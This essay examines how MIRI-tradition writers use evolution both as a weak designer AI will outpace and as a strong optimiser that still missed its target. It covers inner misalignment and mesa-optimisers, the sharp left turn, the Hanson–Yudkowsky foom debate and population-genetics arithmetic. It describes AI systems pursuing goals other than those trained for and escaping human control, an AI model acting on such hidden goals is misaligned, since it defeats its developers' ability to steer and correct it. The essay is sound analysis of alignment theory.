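# Why evolution is described as both too weak and too strong a model for AI development in the MIRI research tradition

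## The two claims about evolution and the terms needed to compare them

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose writers have long argued that AI systems much more capable than people would probably end up outside human control. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it, and Nate Soares, its president, wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares wants a binding freeze on most advanced AI research, a proposal that Jon Bateman, interviewing him for the Carnegie Endowment, called controversial "to say the least". The MIRI research tradition is the body of argument that Yudkowsky began and that Soares and others at or near the institute continue.

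Writers in this tradition often compare AI development with biological evolution in two ways that seem to conflict. Sometimes they describe natural selection as a slow, wasteful design process that people building AI should expect to surpass. At other times they describe it as an intense optimiser that pushed human ancestors towards the single, simple target of leaving copies of their genes, yet produced a species that uses contraception. They conclude from this that people training AI should not count on getting an AI that wants what they trained it for.

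The slow-designer argument makes evolution too weak a model of AI development, in the sense that a forecast based on it will understate how fast and how far AI can go. The missed-target argument treats evolution as strong, and the warning is that a strong process missed anyway. (Forecasters also call evolution too strong in another sense. If they estimate the computing needed for human-level AI from all the computation that evolution involved, they may greatly overstate the search that AI needs.)

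### Selection, training and what they produce

In natural selection, some genes become more common from one generation to the next because they leave more copies than others. In the simplest definition, fitness is the number of offspring an individual leaves. Kaj Sotala, in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties*, gives the example of a moth. If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring, average fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. A gene that raises survival by a third of a percentage point raises average fitness to 4. If the two types start in equal numbers, the fitter one makes up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. Genes can also spread because their carriers help others who carry the same genes, usually relatives. Inclusive genetic fitness counts the effect of this help as well as an individual's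 own offspring.

A neural network is, roughly, a very long formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, takes the sorting of cat and dog photographs as an example. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 30,000 numbers, and the network has to turn those into a 0 for a dog or a 1 for a cat. A loss function scores how wrong its answers are. Training means tuning the parameters to make the loss small, and the usual method is gradient descent:

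θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

Here θ stands for all the parameters and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Every parameter moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and then the calculation repeats.

Natural selection and gradient descent are both outer processes. Each searches for or adjusts an inner process, such as a brain or a trained model, which then acts. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* describes the MIRI picture, in order to reject it, as a slow outer process building a much faster inner one. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes the same two levels in business, where bankruptcy is a slow, crude outer test that eventually removes firms whose quick internal planning no longer matches reality.

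An inner process need not pursue whatever the outer process selected it for. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the standard treatment of this problem. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally, among possible outputs or plans, for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because the human who designed it did the searching. But training could produce a network that is an optimiser, and the network's objective would then be separate from the training algorithm's. The base objective is the one the training algorithm uses to choose between networks, and the mesa-objective is the one the network uses to choose between actions ("mesa" is Greek for "below", as the counterpart of "meta").

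Outer alignment, in this vocabulary, means getting the base objective to match what the programmers want. Inner alignment means getting the mesa-objective to match the base objective. Under inner misalignment, the trained system pursues a goal other than the one it was trained on. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the agent may navigate expertly to the red objects. In that case its skill has carried over to the new maze, but it never had the goal its trainers assumed.

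The paper's other illustration is the relationship between evolution and humans. In a footnote, it describes the comparison as "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" that will not survive intense scrutiny.

### The slow-designer argument

1. Natural selection improves a design only by keeping chance variations that happen to help, and each variation has to spread through the population by births.
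2. Human engineers can plan ahead, change many connected parts at once and copy each other's improvements.
3. Natural selection produced human intelligence all the same, with no foresight and no understanding of what intelligence is.
4. AI developers have the engineers' advantages.
5. Conclusion: AI development can reach human-level intelligence, and pass it, far faster than evolution got there.

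The contrast between selection and engineers comes from Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007). A programmer can design a mechanism with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while by the standard formulas of population genetics even a quite helpful mutation takes hundreds of generations to spread. Intelligence Explosion, a website from 2012, applies this contrast to AI, arguing that because evolution was "blind and stupid", a process with some foresight should search the same space of designs more efficiently. In *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, part of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares use the third premise to answer people who think nobody can build an intelligence without first understanding it. The general view has spread well beyond MIRI. The forum post *Evolution is dumb and slow right* opens by recounting that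 friends in technical AI safety told its author much the same thing.

The fourth premise fits AI development less well now than it did in 2007, when Yudkowsky was comparing evolution with a person writing code. Developers now write a training procedure and use gradient descent to find the parameters, and gradient descent, like evolution, has no foresight. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this in another part of the supplement, *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, where they describe both processes as optimisers that "blindly adjust inner parameters". Engineers still choose the architecture and the data, and they still copy each other's techniques, so part of the premise still holds. The rest now depends on gradient descent itself being a much better searcher than natural selection, which a comparison with human programmers cannot establish.

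### The missed-target argument

1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for one simple criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, over a very long time.
2. Humans do not pursue inclusive genetic fitness. They pursue things that used to go along with it, and they invented contraception.
3. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the way that matters: it favours whatever produces good outward results, and does not write a goal into the system.
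4. Conclusion: training an AI hard on some criterion, even a simple and exact one, is no assurance that the AI will pursue that criterion in situations unlike its training.

Sotala, who disputes the argument, gives a shorter version that goes straight from humans to AI. The third premise is worth stating explicitly because much of the disagreement is about it. Yudkowsky gives the firmest statement of the first premise in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), where he describes hominids in their ancestral environment as "optimized very strictly around this one thing and nothing else". He also offers a reason why competence should carry over to new situations when goals do not. A creature with false beliefs makes bad predictions and suffers for them, so the outer process keeps correcting its beliefs. A goal that merely coincides with the criterion during training causes no such harm, so nothing corrects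 it.

In *A lot of people want kids*, also from the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares observe that people compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm or egg banks. They expect that an AI that cared about kindness the way humans care about genetic fitness would end up pursuing something no human would recognise as kind.

A stronger version of the conclusion needs more evidence. The weak version is that a process can select for one thing and produce a creature that wants another. A single case is enough to show this, and even *The evolution argument sucks*, a hostile LessWrong essay from 2026, accepts it. Yudkowsky makes a stronger claim in *AGI Ruin*, that there are "deep theoretical reasons to expect it to happen again". Using one case to predict the next requires knowing how alike the two cases are.

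### Where the arguments collide

If natural selection is a weak designer, its failure to make humans want genetic fitness may show only that weak designers fail, and a developer with a better method could reasonably be unconcerned. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) makes both claims and attributes the failure to the weakness. It asks why evolution did not build creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness, and answers, "Above all, because evolution is stupid in an absolute sense." The brains of early animals could not reason about distant consequences, so selection gave them short-range rewards such as the taste of fat and sugar. When hominids became able to plan, they planned how to get more of those rewards. Yudkowsky says a human engineer would have seen the opportunity at that point and written the real goal in directly, and there would have been no condoms. A reader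 who thinks gradient descent is less stupid than evolution could reasonably ask whether this explanation still applies.

If natural selection was a powerful optimiser, its failure is much more worrying for anyone relying on training. But the slow-designer argument becomes harder to support, because it is no longer obvious that AI developers will outpace such a powerful process. If human intelligence took an enormous and very strict search, developers might need a comparable one unless there is some specific reason they can do with less, and the argument would have to rest on that reason.

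Yudkowsky saw part of this coming. In *AGI Ruin* he expects readers to object that "gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck" than evolution, and replies that they are setting aside the only observed case, as of 2022, of an outer process producing a general intelligence. That gives a reason to take the case seriously, but it does not settle how much the difference between the two processes matters. *The evolution argument sucks* presses from the other side: nobody knows how much selection pressure there was for humans to want genetic fitness as such. Perhaps selection is perfectly good at instilling goals, and this goal was extremely hard to specify through genes. (The essay also complains that people want to "have it both ways", though the target there is a different one, the habit of presenting evolution as an accurate guide to AI training and retreating to calling it a metaphor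 under criticism.)

### Four ways for an optimiser to be strong

Both suppositions use "weak" and "strong" as if there were one scale. There is at least one precise measure available, from Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*. Take every possible outcome, and find the fraction p that is at least as good, by the process's own standard, as the outcome it achieved. The power of the process in bits is

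power = −log₂ p

so hitting a one-in-a-million target takes about 20 bits. Each bit cuts the space of possibilities in half. Yudkowsky separates power from intelligence, which he takes to be power divided by the resources used, and this is why he can call evolution stupid while admitting that no engineer can build a butterfly. Evolution gets remarkable results at a ruinous price.

Power and resource use are still too coarse for comparing how two processes shape minds. "Optimisation pressure", meaning how strongly a process favours some designs over others, covers four things that can vary separately.

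Information gained per step is how much one round of trial and correction adds to the design. A round is one generation for natural selection and one update on a batch of data for gradient descent. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection gains a handful of bits per generation, and they think gradient descent gains far more per batch. The slow-designer argument relies mostly on this sense.

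Total search is the amount of trying over the whole run, however little is learned from each try. A thief who tries all 10,000 combinations on a bicycle lock does a lot of total search but gets very little information per step. He is certain to open the lock, but each failure rules out only one combination. If the lock showed whether the correct number was higher or lower, 14 tries would be enough, because identifying the combination takes about 13.3 bits and each response would give him about one.

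A large total can also spread thin. Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model in which an outer process has P bits of optimisation to spend across N different situations, each needing its own behaviour. It can tune behaviour directly, or it can spend f(x) bits building an inner optimiser that contributes x bits of its own in every situation. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

To use invented numbers, 1,000 bits of optimisation divided among 100 situations gives 10 bits each. If half of those bits instead go towards an inner optimiser that contributes 20 bits in every situation, each situation gets 5 + 20 = 25 bits. The advantage grows as the world becomes more varied, and they suggest this is why evolution produced brains as well as plants. Once the inner optimiser supplies most of the optimisation, its goal matters a great deal.

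Directness of control is how closely the outer process sets the parts of the finished mind. Gradient descent changes a network's parameters directly, while natural selection changes DNA, which then guides the growth of a brain. Hubinger and colleagues call this indirect route an information funnel. Direct control over parameters is not the same as control over goals, though. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that developers can train on the behaviour they observe but have no general way to put a chosen property inside the system.

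The last sense is steadiness of the target, meaning whether the process rewards the same thing throughout. A developer training an image classifier keeps the criterion fixed. Whether natural selection does too depends on what one takes its criterion to be. Yudkowsky takes it to be inclusive genetic fitness, which never changes. Sotala replies that fitness only measures how strongly selection is favouring some trait, and that the favoured traits change. English moths did better with light wings, then with dark ones when factory soot blackened the cities, then with light ones again after the air cleared. If the traits are the real target, selection never had one constant target for humans to miss, and the first premise of the missed-target argument is false however strong selection was.

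## How MIRI writers came to use evolution in two ways

Yudkowsky was comparing AI with evolution years before gradient descent became the standard way to build AI. The simplest historical explanation for his two uses of the comparison is that he was answering different people. On this account, he stressed evolution's weakness to people who expected AI to arrive slowly or in the distant future, and its strength to people who expected training to give an AI whatever goals its developers had in mind. If that is right, the conflict is fairly harmless, because a writer can stress different features of one thing to different audiences. Some of the texts fit this explanation well, but most of the early ones don't.

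### Evolution as a rival designer

Yudkowsky wrote *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) for AI researchers while working at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. He criticised "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle, such as logical deduction or the brain's parallel wiring, would explain all of intelligence. He thought intelligence was a system of many specialised, interdependent parts. He used evolution to explain how such a system could have arisen, and why people building AI need not follow the same route.

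Yudkowsky's explanation starts from selection's lack of foresight, which means that selection favours a new part only if it helps straight away, alongside parts that are already common. Suppose an eye needs a retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve, and a separate gene for each occurs in 20% of a population. The chance of inheriting all five is 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, so almost nobody has a complete eye for selection to favour. Evolution therefore has to build complex organs one useful step at a time, while a human designer can plan all five parts and add them together. Because of this difference, Yudkowsky expected AI to develop in the reverse order from humans, whose ancestors evolved very complex abilities before general intelligence. A designed AI would probably start as a crude general intelligence and then become more complex.

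In 2002 he already saw evolution as a poor designer whose products AI designers should still take seriously. He called it "a useful inspiration but a dangerous template" and warned programmers that simplifying the human design could leave out something important. Face recognition, one of his examples, looks like a human peculiarity that an early AI could do without, but some evidence from brain damage suggested that the same machinery handles fine visual expertise in general.

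Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks could learn any problem with "a sufficiently shallow fitness gradient relative to available computing power", but he thought they were no substitute for a designed system. Computing power then grew enormously, and the range of problems that networks could learn grew with it.

In 2007, Yudkowsky quantified how slowly natural selection works in *Evolutions Are Stupid*, and used contraception in *Thou Art Godshatter* to help explain why human values are so varied. Neither essay discusses gradient descent. That year he also used evolution to make a separate point, that an optimiser can be completely indifferent to suffering. Some wasps' young eat their prey alive, and old elephants starve once their last teeth fall out. Painless deaths would hardly have reduced the number of offspring, but they would not have increased it either, so nothing selected for them.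 In this comparison evolution stands for the AI itself, whereas in the missed-target argument it stands for the process that trains the AI.

The idea that evolution is weak eventually got its own topic page on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. *Stupidity of Evolution*, by Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, argues that selection can reach only a very limited part of the space of possible designs and searches it very slowly, so it is remarkable that "an accidentally occurring optimizer without a brain works at all". Yudkowsky had made nearly the same remark in June 2008, while arguing with someone who forecast rapid change.

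### The debate with Robin Hanson

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on their shared blog about "foom", the idea that a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the posts, along with an exchange from June 2008 that set up much of the disagreement.

Yudkowsky began the June exchange with "Optimization and the Singularity", which separates an optimising process (the meta level) from the things it produces (the object level). Biology has produced immensely complicated objects, such as cats, with little more than mutation, recombination and reproduction on the meta level. Cats build on earlier animals, so the products improve at an accelerating rate, but they almost never improve natural selection itself. The exceptions, such as cells, DNA and sex, were so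 important that biologists divide the history of life by them. Yudkowsky was unimpressed by how long evolution took to find them, saying that any smart programmer would think of such ideas in the first ten minutes.

Human progress has followed much the same pattern as evolution. Writing and science help people think, but the human brain has not changed since farming began. If an AI could rewrite its own design, each improvement would add to the power available for the next one. Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters should not rely on graphs of past growth. He thought they should compare the optimisation power going in with the quality of the product coming out, and then consider what happens when the product itself supplies that power.

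Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of optimisation power yields one unit of improvement a year. An optimiser whose power stays at 1 produces 10 units of improvement in ten years. If it starts at 1 but each unit of improvement also adds a unit of power, its power doubles every year and it produces 1,023 units in the same period. The return on each unit of power is the same in both cases, but the second total depends on that return staying constant as the easy improvements run out.

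Yudkowsky expected the objection that an AI might need exponentially more rewriting for each further gain. He answered that natural selection had put roughly constant optimisation power into the hominid line, and that each step towards humans doesn't seem to have taken exponentially longer than the last. For most of the essay, he treats evolution as a "blind idiot of a god" from whose slow record forecasters can learn little about AI, but here he uses that record as evidence of what to expect from AI. His reply also needs a measure of a "step" in intelligence, which the essay doesn't supply. He conceded that all of this was "mere analogic reasoning", useful at best for qualitative predictions.

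Hanson answered the same day. He called the theory "meta-level determinism" and pointed out that Yudkowsky had given no theoretical argument for it, but he thought history could test its predictions. If it was right, the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and smaller ones with cells and sex, and later with writing and science. Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of them matched the predicted smaller jumps, and none matched the largest. He admitted that the fossil record is too poor to expect a close match.

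Hanson put more weight on recent history. He estimated that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry changed growth rates by similar amounts, whereas Yudkowsky's theory seems to imply that the arrival of humans made by far the largest change. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did not help farmers much. Hanson guessed that networks of specialists mattered more to the rise of industry than a scientific way of thinking, which had come and gone in many places without much effect.

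In November Hanson opened the main debate with the example of Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse and working hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools, and he spent years leading a skilled team on that plan. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Hanson thought the team fell short because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community, and he asked why a small AI project should do better. Yudkowsky answered that the difference was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work, which was limited for Engelbart's team because its tools didn't improve the members' brains.

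### Two warnings against copying biology

During the same weeks, Yudkowsky was also arguing with people who were more optimistic than he was about building AI. His *Failure By Analogy*, from 18 November 2008, is about enthusiasts who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resemble the human brain. Yudkowsky asked why nobody compared the networks to an earthworm's brain instead. The networks of the time had little in common with biological neurons except that they looked like webs, and he compared the enthusiasts to an alchemist who coats lead in lemon glaze because gold is also yellow. The Wright brothers looked at birds, but Yudkowsky was fairly confident that they did not mention birds in their calculations that the aeroplane would fly.

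This essay describes evolution as strong and, almost immediately afterward, as weak. Yudkowsky suggests that brains may perform well because of "the cumulative selection pressure put into the design", and that the neurons themselves may have nothing to do with it. He then suggests that brains may consist of neurons only because the "blind idiot god" was too stupid to invent transistors. The two suggestions are compatible because the first concerns the total search that went into the brain, while the second concerns limits on the changes selection can make, since replacing a poor building material would require many changes at once. Both are reasons not to expect much from copying the neurons.

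The essay also proposes testing an argument that sounds good by asking how shocked you could justifiably be if its conclusion turned out to be false. An astronomer could justifiably be shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, but someone who had reasoned that house prices would not fall next year because they had not fallen in twenty years could not justifiably be shocked if they fell. Yudkowsky adds that one difference in internal structure can make an analogy fail, however many other similarities there are.

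The missed-target argument does badly on this test if it rests on resemblance alone. Gradient descent could differ from natural selection in one important respect and instil goals perfectly well, and the comparison alone cannot rule this out. One reader objected in the comments that Yudkowsky was just recommending better analogies, ones based on fundamental features, which seems fair. MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, quotes a summary of Yudkowsky's companion essay that allows such reasoning when two things are especially similar "on a deep level". Yudkowsky later gave a deeper reason in *AGI Ruin*: experience corrects false beliefs but not stray goals. This strengthens the argument, but the argument must then rest mainly on that mechanism, with the human case as an illustration.

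Yudkowsky posted *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* on 7 December 2008 as part of the Hanson debate. It criticizes the hope of building AI without understanding intelligence. It opens with a man who admires neural networks because they solve problems without anyone knowing how. Yudkowsky tells him this is bad because, even if the method worked, nobody could predict a good outcome, and for all the builders knew the AI "would go out and slaughter orphans".

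He then lists five proposals that he had heard for getting round the problem:

1. Buy a computer as powerful as the brain and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
2. Wait for intelligence to emerge from the internet.
3. Program in a vast number of common-sense facts.
4. Scan a human brain and duplicate its parts.
5. Use a huge amount of computing power to evolve an AI, since natural selection is known to work.

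Yudkowsky accepted that the fourth and fifth would work eventually, though the fifth might need a computer the size of the Moon and the simulation of a quintillion planets. Here he used evolution's slowness against people who hoped to imitate it, which made their kind of AI look more distant. A commenter called Jeff objected that evolution with sexual reproduction is much faster than Yudkowsky kept saying. Yudkowsky replied that he had based his estimate on how long evolution had taken on Earth and had not calculated it.

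This essay was a misleading guide to which AI methods would succeed. Developers have since built very capable AI by training ever larger neural networks, without the theory of intelligence that Yudkowsky wanted them to find first. He never ruled this out. He wrote that believing in such methods was "not necessarily false", and his complaint in *Failure By Analogy* was about a bad reason for optimism. But he singled out only brain copying and evolution as certain to work in the end, and his tone about the rest was deeply sceptical. By 2012, one reader had objected on *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, a page that reopened the essay for discussion, that machine learning routinely produced algorithms which people did not understand and which beat the alternatives. The Montgolfier brothers similarly built a working balloon while believing that smoke held it up.

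The safety warning has held up much better. An engineer who does not know how a system works will struggle to predict what it will do in new conditions. Yudkowsky reached that conclusion in 2008 without mentioning contraception or genetic fitness, and the success of neural networks has made the problem more pressing.

### Evolution as a model of training

Evolution remained part of arguments about speed in the following years. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the central question as one of returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much a mind gains when it uses its intelligence to improve intelligence. Hominid evolution was one source of evidence. *What is the Singularity Summit*, an undated text for a conference the institute organised, describes the same history in grander terms. It calls human thought "much more powerful than Natural Selection" and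 announces a third era in which thought designs something more powerful than itself.

The comparison between evolution and training became prominent as neural networks came to dominate AI. Its vocabulary comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 account of inner misalignment. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue between a pessimist called Doomimir and an optimist called Simplicia, gives a good reason for the shift. Doomimir argues that AI companies have not designed their systems in the old sense, because gradient descent does the detailed engineering. If so, evolution is the only known precedent. Simplicia objects that she had hoped for evidence about AI and is instead getting "the same analogy to an unrelated field" that she has been hearing for fifteen years.

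MIRI writers were using evolution in both ways by the early 2020s. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky rejected forecasts that used the amount of computation in evolution to estimate how much AI would need. A few months later, *AGI Ruin* presented evolution's failure to make humans pursue genetic fitness as a central warning about training. Soares's "sharp left turn" argument, also from 2022, combined the two themes. It predicts that an AI's capabilities will suddenly extend to new areas but its alignment will not, as he thinks happened with humans. Pope replies that the human jump had causes specific to evolution, because almost everything animals learned used to be lost when they died. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* repeats the warning about training in a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For", and its online supplement also argues that evolution is a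 slow designer.

Yudkowsky described evolution as a bad engineer at least five years before he used it to show that selecting for success at something need not produce a creature that wants it. A commenter on *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* writes that the analogy was "originally supposed" to make the second point, which may be true of the comparison between evolution and machine learning.

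### Anson Ho's survey

In late 2021 Anson Ho surveyed the evolutionary arguments about AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to transformative. He found that some people use evolution as an analogy, arguing that AI will follow a similar course, while others use it as a disanalogy, arguing that AI will move faster because evolution lacked some advantage that AI has. He thought many of these comparisons were potentially weak.

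Ho sorted the comparisons into three levels. Two are the outer and inner processes, which he calls algorithms. The third, effects, covers what they produce together, such as how suddenly intelligence appeared. Ho took the first two from the neuroscience writer Steven Byrnes and added the third because takeoff is mostly a question about effects. He also scored his confidence in each classification out of five. A selection of them gives an idea of the range:

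| What Ho compared | Classification | Confidence | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken to reach human-level intelligence | Analogy | 4/5 | Effects |
| Computation needed | Analogy | 4/5 | Inner and outer |
| Gains from accumulating culture | Analogy | 3/5 | Outer and effects |
| Structure of the learning system | Analogy | 2/5 | Inner and outer |
| Changing selection pressures | Disanalogy | 4/5 | Outer |
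| Optimisation objectives | Disanalogy | 3/5 | Inner and outer |
| Order in which skills appear | Disanalogy | 1/5 | Inner |
| Drivers of an intelligence explosion | Disanalogy | 5/5 | Inner and outer |

Ho's score of 4 for the time taken means he was fairly sure it belongs among the analogies, but it is little guide to how far anyone should trust a forecast based on it. He gave the 5 to advantages that AI could have and animals lack, such as exact copying and self-modification, though he labels that one an "uncertainty score", presumably by mistake. Some entries have dated. For example, under optimisation objectives, Ho contrasted organisms that must cope with many tasks with AI systems that learn narrow ones. Today's general-purpose models have made that much less true, and Ho had already given GPT-3's unplanned ability to do simple arithmetic as a possible counterexample.

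Ho thought it reasonable to use evolution to argue that something is possible, but riskier to take numbers from it. One contributor to *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists facts about neural networks that evolution would lead one to expect. Models can fit their training data too closely, much as species can adapt too closely to a niche. Models trained to resist attacks usually perform worse overall, just as antibiotic-resistant bacteria lose out to ordinary ones when no antibiotics are present. Others doubt that evolution helps much at all. A second contributor replies that these are explanations after the fact, and that brains have inspired real advances in deep learning while he knows of none that came from evolution. He thinks even a modest knowledge of deep learning makes the analogy redundant. *The evolution argument sucks* makes a similar complaint. It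 compares relying on evolution to estimating the casualties of the Russo-Ukrainian war from the fact that most wars have fewer than a million, when there is direct evidence about the war itself.

This criticism does more damage to forecasts than to the weak version of the missed-target argument, which needs only the one example.

### Whether different opponents explain the two uses

The idea that MIRI writers used evolution in two ways because they were answering different opponents fits 2021 and 2022 best. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky cited evolution's inefficiency against people whose methods could put advanced AI decades away. In *AGI Ruin*, he cited its failure to make humans pursue genetic fitness against people who hoped that training would be enough to make AI safe.

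That explanation works much less well for 2008. Hanson was hardly expecting a slow future, since by Yudkowsky's account he thought the next great innovation might have the world economy doubling every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether past growth was any guide to a self-improving AI, and whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else. The people Yudkowsky argued against in *Failure By Analogy* and *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* thought they already had a recipe for AI, and he used evolution's stupidity to discourage them. In 2002 his opponents were researchers with too simple a theory. *Thou Art Godshatter* is also hard to explain this way because it makes both claims in one essay, using evolution's stupidity to explain why evolution missed its target. The book's supplement also offers both arguments to the same general readers.

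The second group of opponents is also hard to identify. When Doomimir refutes the idea that training on a reward produces a mind that pursues that reward, Simplicia agrees that it "sounds like a really dumb idea". She thinks developers can learn which training methods produce which results, and choose accordingly. Someone with this view can accept everything the human example proves and still be optimistic.

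A better explanation is that the texts compare evolution with different things. In 2002, and in most of the 2008 essays, Yudkowsky compared it with human designers, who have foresight, and it looked weak. Once gradient descent was doing the designing, he and others compared evolution with gradient descent, which has no foresight either, and stressed that evolution had optimised hard and still missed its target. Ho's survey shows how easily the two comparisons can be confused. Following Byrnes, it treats human researchers as the outer algorithm in AI development and gradient descent as an example of the inner one, whereas in the missed-target argument gradient descent is the outer process and the trained model is the inner one.

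This also helps explain *Thou Art Godshatter*. In 2007, Yudkowsky was still comparing evolution with an engineer, so he could blame the missed target on evolution's stupidity. The change of comparison is an inference from the texts, and Yudkowsky may have had other reasons for it.

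## Population genetics: how fast natural selection learns

In 2007, Yudkowsky used arithmetic to support his claim that natural selection is a poor designer, which makes the claim easier to check than most of what he has written about evolution. *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* uses standard textbook formulas to calculate how long one useful mutation takes to spread. The next day he tried to calculate how much natural selection can learn in total, but he acknowledged that this second calculation partly failed.

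### How long one useful mutation takes to spread

Suppose a mutation gives its carriers a fitness advantage of s, so that on average they leave 1 + s times as many children as everyone else. In a population of N, the number of generations before everyone carries it (biologists call this fixation) is about

generations to fixation = 2 ln(N) / s

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula comes from compounding. One carrier in a population of N gives odds of about 1 to N. Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + s, and the gene is nearly universal once they reach N to 1. The odds therefore have to grow by a factor of N², which takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations when s is small.

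A mutation with a 3% advantage, which Yudkowsky calls pretty large, takes 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, or roughly 19,000 years at 25 years per generation. A population five times larger adds only 107 generations, because the time grows with the logarithm of population size. The size of the advantage matters much more. With a 1% advantage in a population of a million (his figure for humans in hunter-gatherer times), a gene takes 2,763 generations, or about 69,000 years. When a reader asked whether these numbers were limits, Yudkowsky replied that they were averages, and that a result ten times faster or slower would be very surprising.

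They are also averages for mutations that succeed, and most don't:

probability of fixation = 2s

A new mutation starts in one individual, who may die childless for reasons that have nothing to do with the gene. Even with a 3% advantage, the mutation has only a 6% chance of fixation, meaning that it spreads to the whole population. The same mutation can occur again, but Yudkowsky estimates that this takes a hundred generations in a population of a million with one copying error per hundred million DNA bases. At those odds, it would take about 17 occurrences on average, or some 1,700 generations, to produce a copy that survives. That copy would then take another 921 generations to spread.

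Adaptations made of interdependent parts take even longer to evolve. Suppose gene A is useful by itself, and gene B gives a 5% advantage but only to animals that have A. While 1% of the population has A, B helps only one carrier in a hundred, so its average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of fixation is 0.1%. That chance rises to 10% once everyone has A. After B has spread, an improved version of A that depends on B can begin to spread, and so on. Yudkowsky allows about a thousand generations for each step and several million years for the finished adaptation.

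This is less strictly sequential than he makes it sound. When half the population has A, B already has an average advantage of 2.5% and a 5% chance of fixation, so the steps can overlap. More importantly, thousands of unrelated mutations can spread at the same time. The 768 generations are the delay for each mutation and don't determine how many can spread in a given period. Working out how fast selection learns requires some limit on that number.

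### The one-bit speed limit

Biologists had been looking for such a limit since at least the early 1960s. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, measured an organism's genetic information by how unlikely it was to arise by chance, on the same logarithmic scale that Yudkowsky later used for optimisation power. He put the maximum gain at 1 bit per generation, taking a generation as the time in which the population could double. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*, later translated the standard equations of selection into information theory and concluded that selection causes populations to accumulate information about their environment.

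Robert Worden extended the limit to species that reproduce sexually in a 1995 paper, and Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, restates and defends the result. He counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. If half of a species has blue eyes and half has brown, and selection turns the whole species blue-eyed, the species has gained one bit. For a species in which each couple has c children on average, his limit is

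maximum gain = log₂(c / 2) bits per generation

In a stable population, an average of two children per couple survive to replace their parents, so selection can add at most 1 bit of information per generation if couples have four children, and 3 bits if they have sixteen. All traits under selection share this total, so Worden expects the brain to gain less than 1 bit per generation. He accepts that his argument is not a rigorous proof.

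The actual rate could be much lower than the limit. Worden imagines a new sense organ that needs 40 bits of design and eventually raises fitness by 20%. All 40 bits would arise together by chance in about one in a trillion animals, so the organ has to evolve in stages, say ten of 4 bits each, with every stage raising fitness by 2%. One animal in sixteen will have the right 4 bits by luck, and that group needs around 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten stages take 1,300 generations, which is 0.03 bits per generation.

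### Yudkowsky's 25 megabytes

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky (2007) adopted this speed limit and estimated it at roughly 1 bit per generation for mammals. He then calculated for himself how much information selection can keep.

Copying errors constantly damage genes, and selection has to remove the damage. Yudkowsky relied on a rule that biologists sometimes summarise as "one mutation, one death". A mutation that kills every carrier disappears after one death, and one that kills one carrier in 10,000 may spread to 10,000 people first but still disappears after one death on average. Maintaining a base of DNA that matters therefore takes about the same amount of selection however much it matters. With an error rate of one in 10⁸ per base and only 1 bit of selection per generation, a mammal could maintain about 10⁸ meaningful bases. Each base holds 2 bits,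 so everything that natural selection has specified about a human being would have to fit in 25 megabytes.

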